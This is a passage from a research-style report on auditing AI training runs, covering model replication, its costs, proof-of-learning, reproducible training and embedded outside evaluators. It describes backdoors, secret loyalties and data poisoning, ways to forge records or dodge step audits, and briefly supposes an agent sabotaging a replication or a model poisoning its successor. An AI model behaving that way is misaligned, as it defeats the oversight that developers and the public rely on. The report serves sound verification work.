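Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models will accept 0.5% of false claims. If the less accurate model shares all of the other's errors, both will accept 5%. In tests on 15 open-weight models, with judgements read from the models' internal activity, choosing a pair from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. These tests used factual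 claims, and the results may differ for hidden dispositions.

Agreement does count against broad, frequent dispositions that a developer added outside the recipe. In the earlier illustration, 5% of models contained an undocumented addition, which produced a detectable difference 80% of the time, and innocent causes produced one in 10% of the other models. Using the same symbols as before, the probability of an addition after finding *no* difference is:

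*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *i*)) = 0.01 ÷ 0.865, or about 1.2%

So agreement cuts the probability from 5% to just over 1%. But if the addition is a secret loyalty with a trigger that the tests never include, the models are no more likely to differ than they would be from innocent causes alone. Then *d* equals *i*, and the probability stays at 5% however closely the models agree.

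The table assumes that several replicas followed the recipe closely and that the original matched them on every test.

| Behaviour the original might have | Example | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and frequent, added outside the recipe | It recommends one airline in most answers | Strong evidence against it, if the tests covered the subject |
| Slight but common, added outside the recipe | It praises one politician a little too often | Weak evidence against it, because chance variation could hide the gap |
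| Limited to a rare subject | It sabotages software for one bank | Its rate is probably below 3/*n* on prompts like the *n* tested |
| Set off by a secret string | It obeys anyone who types a password | Almost nothing |
| Learned from the published text or a shared base model | It writes gibberish after a phrase planted on web pages | Nothing, because the replicas learn it too |
| Passed on by a teacher | It denies facts that its teacher also denied | Nothing if the replicas had the same teacher, and some evidence against it if they had a different one |
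| Produced by the published method | It has a blind spot like KataGo's | Nothing, because a faithful replica should have it as well |

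## What does a replication cost?

A convincing comparison needs several replicas, because a single one might be unusual, so replicators have to pay for the same training several times. They also pay for data, failed runs, skilled staff and testing. A rough budget looks like this:

total = *F* + *m* × (*C* ÷ *s*) + (*m* + 1) × *E*

*F* is the one-time cost of staff, data and trial runs. *m* is the number of replicas, *C* is the computing cost of one full run, and *s* is the share of runs that finish without serious faults. *E* is the cost of testing one model, multiplied by *m* + 1 because the original needs testing too.

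### A budget for seven billion weights

The ten models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* use the Llama 2 7B design, which has 6.7 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so each run of 210 billion tokens needed roughly 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. An A100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2020, does about 1.56 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its peak speed, so one run takes about 15,000 chip-hours. That costs about $30,000 at $2 a chip-hour, the price that *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes for its experiments.

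Failed runs and trial runs add to the cost. Two of the ten largest Pythia runs described earlier went visibly wrong, and at that rate each usable replica costs $37,500. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes small models trained entirely on machine-written text, reports 16,044 chip-hours for the project, of which 6,145 went on producing the final dataset and the rest on development. At that ratio of development to production, trial runs for the seven-billion-weight model would cost about $48,000.

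Testing is cheap by comparison. Three million answers from each model are enough to catch a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol's prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, using it to judge the answers would cost about $3,300 per model if each answer were 500 tokens long. Generating the answers would cost a few hundred dollars more.

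The table uses these figures and assumes that two engineers work for six months, at a cost of $200,000 a year each, and that the developer has published the data. A one-sided ranking test needs nineteen replicas to reach the 5% level.

| Expense | 3 replicas | 19 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Trial runs | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Full runs, including failures | $112,500 | $712,500 |
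| Testing, at $4,000 per model | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $376,500 | $1,040,500 |

With three replicas, staff cost more than computing. The staff cost listed for 19 replicas is probably too low, because people have to check what the judge flags. At 3,000 false alarms per model, as in the earlier example, and one minute per alarm, checking 20 models would take 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person.

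Ordinary benchmarks need far less computation. *Register Always Matters* (2025) used 10,752 chip-hours to train each of its 19 models and only about 300 to test all of them, even though each was tested at 50 points in its training. Chang and colleagues needed many more answers, 124,520 from each of their 150 models, because they were measuring a disposition.

Data can also be a real expense if the recipe requires examples written by another model and the developer hasn't released them. Replacing the 800,000 examples behind DeepSeek's distilled models, at an assumed 5,000 tokens each, would cost $40,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price. The total in *It's All Training* excludes the cost of the calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that produced some of its training examples.

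### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek

Building a new model that performs as well as an old one is usually cheaper than replicating the old one. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy estimates that the company's training of GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In early 2026, his nanochat project matched GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73, using eight H100 GPUs for three hours. But nanochat is not a replication, because it uses different training text and a different design. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Those figures come from small experiments, but they suggest that most of the savings from better methods come from changing the training text, which a faithful replicator must not do.

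For models with about one billion weights, *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports around 1,000 H100-hours to train on 100 billion tokens. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 5,700 hours on the slower A100 for a Pythia-type model. The larger entries in the table come from the developers' own accounts. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

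| Model | Year | Chip-hours for one run | Cost of one run | Cost of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5,400 (Google TPU v3) | $43,000 at 2019 prices | $129,000 |
| nanochat, matching GPT-2's scores | 2026 | 24 (H100) | $73 | $219 |
| 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 2026 | 1,000 (H100) | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Pythia type, one billion weights | 2026 | 5,700 (A100) | $11,400 | $34,200 |
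| Llama 2 7B design, 210 billion tokens | 2024 | 15,000 (A100) | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 1.3 million (H100) | $2.6 million | $7.8 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, all stages | 2025 | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million | $8.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million | $16.7 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training only | 2025 | 147,000 (H800) | $0.3 million | $0.9 million |

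Except for GPT-2 and nanochat, all the costs assume $2 an hour.

A model's size is a poor guide to the cost of replicating it. Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than the models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, but training it took nearly 90 times as many chip-hours, mainly because Meta used about 15 trillion tokens. A university group could afford three replicas of a model from that paper, but few could afford three of a model trained as much as the ones people use.

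Chip-hour counts also don't transfer well between machines. *Register Always Matters* used AMD chips on LUMI, a European public supercomputer, and counted each half of a chip separately. Its models needed about 11 times as many hours per token as a slightly smaller model that another team trained on H100s for *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

Published cost figures often cover only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research institute, says the usual counts of training computation in regulation often omit the computation used for distillation, generating synthetic data and training models to reason. Someone with a complete training recipe can skip most of the research that led to it, but someone with an incomplete one has to repeat part of that research,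 as the DAPO team did when its first run fell short of DeepSeek's score.

### The frontier

No outsider has a recipe for the leading closed models, so the price of replicating one is hypothetical. For a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the calculation is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour

Three replicas would cost about $420 million, and 19 would cost about $2.6 billion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computation than this. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter there notes that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

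The $140 million estimate is probably too low. Real runs tend to take longer than calculated. *It's All Training* cites 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 8B, which should take 500,000 chip-hours at this speed, but Meta reported 1.3 million. The assumed price of $2 an hour is also low. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* gives Amazon's price in October 2026 as $14.208 an hour for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip. If a B200 does 2.3 times as much work as an H100, an H100-hour of work costs about $6.20, and the frontier run would cost about $430 million. If the run were also as slow as Meta's, it would cost more than $1 billion.

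### Cheaper designs

If the developer has released the base model, repeating only the post-training is much cheaper. R1's post-training took DeepSeek 147,000 chip-hours, including R1-Zero and the preparation of training examples, which is about 5% of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Three replicas of the post-training would cost $0.9 million, compared with $17.6 million for three complete replicas. As explained earlier, this design misses anything already in the base model but is more sensitive to anything added later.

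The saving is shrinking as developers do more of their training in the later stages. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took up 90 to 99% of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, and says developers now rely heavily on other methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's figures showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan uses such cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add. To replicate models like these, a replicator would have to repeat that stage too.

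If replicators suspect one part of pretraining, they can start from weights that the developer saved just before it. By the same calculation as for the frontier, repeating Olmo 3 32B's second phase of base training once, on 100 billion tokens, would take about 13,000 chip-hours and cost $27,000, roughly 1% of the cost of the whole model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* used a similar shortcut to estimate chance variation, repeating the last 10% of training three times because whole runs were too expensive to repeat.

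This design can't detect anything introduced before the weights were saved, and replicators have to trust the developer about when it saved them. They also still need more than one repeat. Chang and colleagues cite Lu and others (2026), who found that copies of one model refused different requests after identical post-training, even though the copies differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text.

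Smaller models allow many more replicas for the same compute. Based on the hours in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, the 45 runs that van der Wal and colleagues added to the Pythia family took about 46,000 A100-hours, almost the same as training three models with seven billion weights each. But there may be no original of the same size to compare small replicas with. They can show whether the published text tends to produce a behaviour, but the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that the result may not hold for the full-size model.

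Researchers already limit repeat training runs, even for models much smaller than the ones people use. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the main experiments trained models with up to three billion weights, with one run per configuration. The team could afford three seeds only for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions.

### How much work can AI agents do?

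AI agents can already do part of the engineers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

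The agents' strengths suit a replication fairly well, because a replicator has weeks of training runs to watch. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. The harder part of a replication is filling gaps in the recipe. That takes research judgement, and the OpenAI staff interviewed criticised the agents' judgement. The *RECLAIM* results on published papers also suggest that agents are weaker at this part, since they did worse when they had to train the model themselves.

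Agents are expensive too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. If the two engineers in the example budget did the same for six months, they would spend about $600,000, three times their pay, so they would have to use agents much less. Even if agents did all the engineers' work for free, that would save about half of the $376,500 budget but less than 0.1% of the cost of three frontier replicas.

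An agent with a secret loyalty might also sabotage a replication that would reveal that loyalty. Replicators should therefore avoid using the suspected developer's models to prepare the data, train the replica or judge the answers.

### Who could pay?

The developer could pay for a replication most easily. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $140 million in about a day and a quarter. The developer also has the complete training recipe. Retraining its own model from audited data could protect it against an employee or intruder who had tampered with the original run. Customers might value that assurance, but the retraining would do little to reassure anyone who suspected the company's leaders.

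Rival developers have the chips, the skills and a commercial reason to find fault. That commercial interest also makes their findings suspect, so someone else would need to be able to check their replicas. They might also hesitate to start a practice that competitors could use against them.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although that share may grow. Governments have some of the rest, and they have a reason to care about secret loyalties in models that officials or soldiers use. Public supercomputers have already handled work on a useful scale. The 19 models in *Register Always Matters* took about 204,000 chip-hours on LUMI, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B was also trained on a public supercomputer.

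Universities could afford the smaller designs, but academics have more incentive to publish a surprising result than to spend a year finding that a model matches its replicas. A bank or ministry about to rely on an open-weight model might pay for a post-training replication, but every other user would benefit without contributing. This free-rider problem makes public or charitable funding more likely than a commercial market for replications.

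### Legal limits

Copyright can prevent an exact replication even when the developer has named all its data. The original Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The site hosting Books3 removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Anyone repeating that training now has to either leave the books out, which makes the replication inexact, or find another copy and accept the legal risk.

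The law on training itself is more permissive in some places. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research. Companies have a narrower exception that lets copyright holders opt out, so a university may be able to repeat training that a private auditor can't. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a US federal judge ruled that training on the books at issue was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Neither rule gives replicators a right to data that the developer keeps private.

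Contracts can restrict distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Whether a replica built only for an audit competes with OpenAI is debatable, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against building one. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation. The terms matter most when a recipe uses a closed model as the teacher. Replicators may then need permission from the company that owns it to generate the answers again, and they may be unable to do so once the company has withdrawn the model.

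## Can the original training run be checked directly?

A replica comes from a different training run, so it gives only indirect evidence about how the developer trained the original. With the right records, auditors can instead repeat parts of the original run and check whether they get the recorded results. Chance differences between models then matter much less, because each repeat starts from the original's weights and data. But the developer has to cooperate, usually from before training begins.

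### How programmers check software

Anyone can check a downloaded program by compiling its source code into machine code and seeing whether the result matches the download exactly. This requires a reproducible build, in which the developers have removed anything that makes the compiled output vary, such as embedded dates.

This check fails if the compiler is corrupt. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the login program. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same trick to every new version of the compiler. The source looks clean, but everyone who builds the login program with that compiler gets the same backdoor. Replicas built on a tampered base model have much the same problem.

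Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s, exposes the trick with a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The two compilers translate differently, so the program from step 1 has different machine code from the suspect. It should still do the same job, so in step 2 it should produce an exact copy of the suspect. The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

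Training a replica resembles step 1, because outsiders use a different process to produce something that should behave the same. Programmers can then make an exact comparison, but rounding differences make this impossible for ordinary training.

### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning settles for an approximate match. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021 so that people could prove they owned a model by showing that they had done the work of training it. It goes as follows:

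1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. Each saved set is a checkpoint. The developer also records the data used between checkpoints.
2. An auditor chooses a few of these intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training with the recorded data.
3. The auditor accepts the record if the repeated training ends close enough to the developer's next checkpoint.

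Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure closeness like this:

error = distance between the repeated and recorded end weights ÷ distance the repeated weights moved from the start

The error is 0 for an exact match and 1 when the recorded weights are off by as much as the weights moved over the whole interval. The auditor has to tolerate some error because of rounding, and a cheat can exploit that. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with up to 500,000 weights and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in their own honest reruns. For an image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one fabricated run, the cheat computed only 35 of the 50 steps in an interval, and the resulting error of 0.58 passed because the tolerance was 0.65.

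Auditors also lack the resources to repeat every interval. With ten checks per run, Nguyen and colleagues would have caught a single tampered interval only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

Some attacks forge the training record itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes three ways a dishonest developer could do this. The developer can choose starting weights that are already close to the finished model, invent data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or join checkpoints from two different runs and leave out the data used in the first part of the second run.

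### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues wanted to verify which data had trained a model, not just how much work had gone into it. Their protocol has the developer fix more in advance and gives the auditor a cheap test for every interval:

1. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number of its choice and uses the result as the seed. This seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data.
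2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints and gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms the starting weights.
4. For each interval, the auditor tests whether the model briefly memorised a sample of the documents it supposedly trained on.
5. The auditor repeats the training for any interval that looks suspicious.

Step 1 makes it hard to invent data that steers the weights, because changing one character of one document changes the order of the entire dataset. Step 4 relies on a pattern that the researchers found in GPT-2 and Pythia models. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure this as:

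memorisation = average prediction error on unseen text − prediction error on the document

If the developer really used a batch of documents in the tenth interval, the memorisation score for those documents should jump at the tenth checkpoint. Testing 1% of the documents this way takes the auditor about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, not counting any reruns.

The test is good at detecting documents that the developer claims to have used but didn't use. In experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, it could distinguish complete intervals from ones missing as little as 5% of their data. But it can't detect extra documents, because the auditor doesn't have them to test. To find those, the auditor has to look for intervals in which the weights moved unusually far. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to one interval produced a visible jump, as did adding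 5% more text of a different kind (computer code).

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't detect small additions or backdoors, so it would miss a few hundred planted documents. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and nobody can hash that data in advance.

### Making training exact

Auditors would not need a tolerance if two machines could produce identical numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this on three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates with more digits than necessary and then rounds, which removes most of the small differences between chips. Occasionally one chip gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, which round to different whole numbers, so the developer records which way it rounded the borderline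 cases and the auditor copies those choices.

An auditor who repeats the whole run and gets a different result can then use binary search to find the first step where the two runs differ. The two sides compare hashes of their weights at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the disputed step to find out who is wrong. The largest model Srivastava and colleagues tested had 117 million weights, and they only fine-tuned it.

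*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors a way to reproduce a chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. It shows that the same short multiplication gives 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. The researchers fed carefully chosen numbers to several chips to work out the order in which each one adds and where it rounds, then wrote a program that does the same. The developer can keep using its usual fast code for these multiplications, which make up most of the computation in training. An auditor would still have to reproduce the remaining operations and the order in which a cluster's chips combined their results.

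### Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model whose entire pretraining run outsiders can repeat exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe training the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

Their software library, RepOps, is bitwise reproducible, meaning it gives exactly the same numbers on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. It always adds numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster on a particular chip. Some chips can multiply two numbers and add a third with one rounding instead of two, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all the others do the same. It calculates each random number from the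 seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers are the same however many processors share the work.

The data also has to arrive in the same order. Normally, changing the number of chips changes which documents end up in the same batch. Open-1B uses one fixed sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, that depends only on the seed and the data files. Adding chips changes which chip loads a window, but not which step uses it. When engineering problems forced the team to restart from earlier checkpoints, this fixed order meant they could confirm each restart by checking that the repeated steps had the same hashes as before.

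To check a step, an auditor loads the weights from just before it and repeats the work of all 48 chips, one after another, on a single machine. The auditor adds up the results in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one. If the developer had secretly added one extra document to that step, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

The run took 48 H100 chips 29.5 days, or about 34,000 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $68,000. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training costs roughly five times as much as standard training, but that figure excludes the time spent calculating the hashes the audit needs. Their measurements on all 48 chips are more complete.

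| Training method | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit numbers, no hashes | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit numbers, a hash for every step (the released run) | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, 16-bit numbers, no hashes | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

The team expects to remove most of the hashing overhead by moving it onto the chips. Using 8-bit numbers saves time but makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. The slow speed also limited how much text the team could train on. OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as much text and averages 61.5 on ten standard tests, compared with 50.1 for Open-1B.

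The team could have trained six or seven ordinary models of the same design for the price of this run. But a complete audit could establish that the original was trained according to its recipe, which a handful of replicas couldn't do.

### How many steps do auditors need to check?

At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to audit a typical step and about 21,000 hours to audit the whole run. They therefore want many independent auditors to certify different steps.

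If the auditors choose steps at random, the chance that they catch at least one altered step is:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵃ

If investigators replay a random share *f* of the training steps and the developer altered *a* steps, the chance that they replay at least one altered step is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵃ. If they replay 10% of the steps and the developer altered ten, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

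| Share of steps replayed | One altered step | Ten altered steps | 250 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An audit that replayed 10% of the training steps would very probably catch a developer that spread 250 planted documents over 250 steps. But a typical step of Open-1B contains about 3,500 documents of average length, so all 250 could fit into one step. The auditors would then need to replay every step to be certain of finding them. Planting all the documents in one step might not work as well as spreading them through training, especially if that step came early and the model had time to forget them.

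The checkpoints make random sampling harder than the formula suggests. To replay a step between two checkpoints, an auditor must first replay every step since the earlier checkpoint. Replaying whole blocks of 100 steps would be more practical, and each block would take an H100 about a day. But if a developer put all ten altered steps in one block, an audit of 10% of the blocks would have only a 10% chance of catching them. Volunteers might also prefer the first step after each checkpoint, because they can replay it without replaying any others first. If they all did that, they would leave 99% of the run unchecked.

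A dishonest developer could also recruit fake auditors to certify the altered steps. Their approval would make the audit look more complete than it was, but it couldn't override a mismatch that someone else found, because anyone can replay a disputed step.

Open-1B is also limited as an example of how to check assistants because it is only a base model. Donaghy and colleagues report no fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, so their audit stops before the stages in which OpenAI's goblins appeared. Fine-tuning uses similar calculations and should be fairly easy to add. Reinforcement learning would be harder, because auditors would have to reproduce every answer the model wrote during training and every score it received.

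Second, RepOps is Gensyn's proprietary library, so an error or a deliberate trick in it could affect both the original run and every replay. This is the same problem as Thompson's compiler, and a version of Wheeler's solution should work. RepOps fixes the order of the arithmetic, so another team could write its own library to the same rules and check that the hashes still match.

### Training Witnesses

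Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also published in September 2026, keep the developer's usual arithmetic and have its own computers do the checking as training proceeds. At each update of the weights, a recording program does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the training data, of the weights before and after the update, and of the running averages that the training method keeps.
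2. It signs this record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can change or remove an entry later without breaking the chain.
3. It then makes a random draw to decide whether to check the update. In the tests, it chose 1% of updates.
4. For a chosen update, it repeats the calculation with the declared training code and compares the results.

The developer has to commit to a result before a draw decides which updates will be checked, so it can't cheat only on the unchecked ones. Outsiders later verify the chain of records, which takes far less computation than training.

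The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, is a limited number of weighted sums. Changing only a few weights in one row of a weight matrix always changes at least one sum. To keep every sum the same, a cheat must change many weights, which makes a random check of individual weights more likely to find a changed one. When the researchers trained a model to misbehave while keeping its sketch unchanged, they could still detect every version they tried.

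The method adds much less overhead than Open-1B's. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Those timings come from two chips and 100 million tokens, so the overhead on a large cluster is uncertain. If the slowdown were the same for the $140 million frontier run discussed earlier, it would add about $27 million, compared with $560 million for a fivefold slowdown.

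In tests that replayed 1% of updates, the system almost always detected altered data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The researchers spread the altered data evenly through training. A developer that altered only one update would have about a 99% chance of escaping the replays, or about 90% if it altered ten.

Outsiders can also use the records to check whether a particular text was in the training data, without seeing the rest of it. With a fully open model, they could look for fingerprints that match nothing in the published dataset. If the data is private, they can only check texts they already have, so they would have to guess the text of a planted document.

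All of this depends on the recording program, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proofs assume that a cryptographic method guarantees that the program records truthfully. Their working system instead uses a faster substitute, a scrambled program that they assume the developer can't imitate, copy or modify unnoticed. This program shares a Python session with the developer's own code, and the researchers call their protection against interference there best-effort. A company with skilled engineers and a strong motive might defeat these measures. Outsiders also need to inspect the starting weights, because a behaviour planted there would not appear as an irregular update.

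A purely cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine and could keep the data private, but it is still far too slow for general use. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images.

### What a verified run leaves open

A complete audit of a run like Open-1B's would confirm that the declared data and procedure produced the released weights, which would settle whether the recipe was complete, at least for the stages it covered. It would not show that the data was harmless. Donaghy and colleagues' dataset contains 332 million documents, most of them web pages, and if strangers had planted 250 of those, every hash would still match. Their claim that an auditor could be certain which biases may be present is therefore too optimistic.

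An exact audit also can't reveal whether the developer picked this run from several candidates because it liked the model's leanings. Nguyen and colleagues' system partly addresses this problem by keeping a permanent public record of every run submitted for checking, including rejected ones. But developers don't have to submit their experiments, so they could still choose between runs in private.

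### Outside assessors inside AI companies

The companies behind the leading closed models publish neither their training data nor their checkpoints, so outsiders can't replay the training runs. The nearest substitute is to let a few outsiders examine training from inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that these evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

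Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its reports. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it can't publish but evaluators may need to see, so training is within the intended scope. But assessing a training process could mean anything from interviewing engineers to searching the data, and neither Amodei's pledge nor this description of access commits Anthropic to having a run replayed.

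OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who will examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two of them have described work that touches on training:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study models during training, testing and internal use, and ask whether training rewards attempts to undermine human control.
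- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after post-training.

Apollo examines training runs, but it is looking for behaviour that training encourages and isn't trying to verify which data was used. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, not its training data. Either team might find a secret loyalty, but neither is tasked with checking the training data against a declared list.

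Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks, such as a misaligned model inside the company that tries to poison its successor. This is a good reason to observe training as it happens. A replica trained from the company's official recipe would not reproduce the interference, and outsiders who found a difference between the two models would have no way to trace its cause.

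Critics doubt that these arrangements are independent or broad enough. Gyges points out that METR staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors.

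The public also has to take much of what the assessors find on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and Anthropic said the information could help competitors. That assessment was about the speed of AI research, but evidence about training data would probably be just as sensitive.

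Assessors could combine inside access with the technical methods. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might give an auditor only hashes of its data and weights, and supply the originals on a secure cluster during the check. Assessors already working at the company could replay random training steps on that cluster without taking data away. Replaying 1% of the $140 million run would cost about $1.4 million if the company had kept suitable checkpoints. If a step failed the check, the assessors could ask for records of who had changed the data and what they had written about it at the time.
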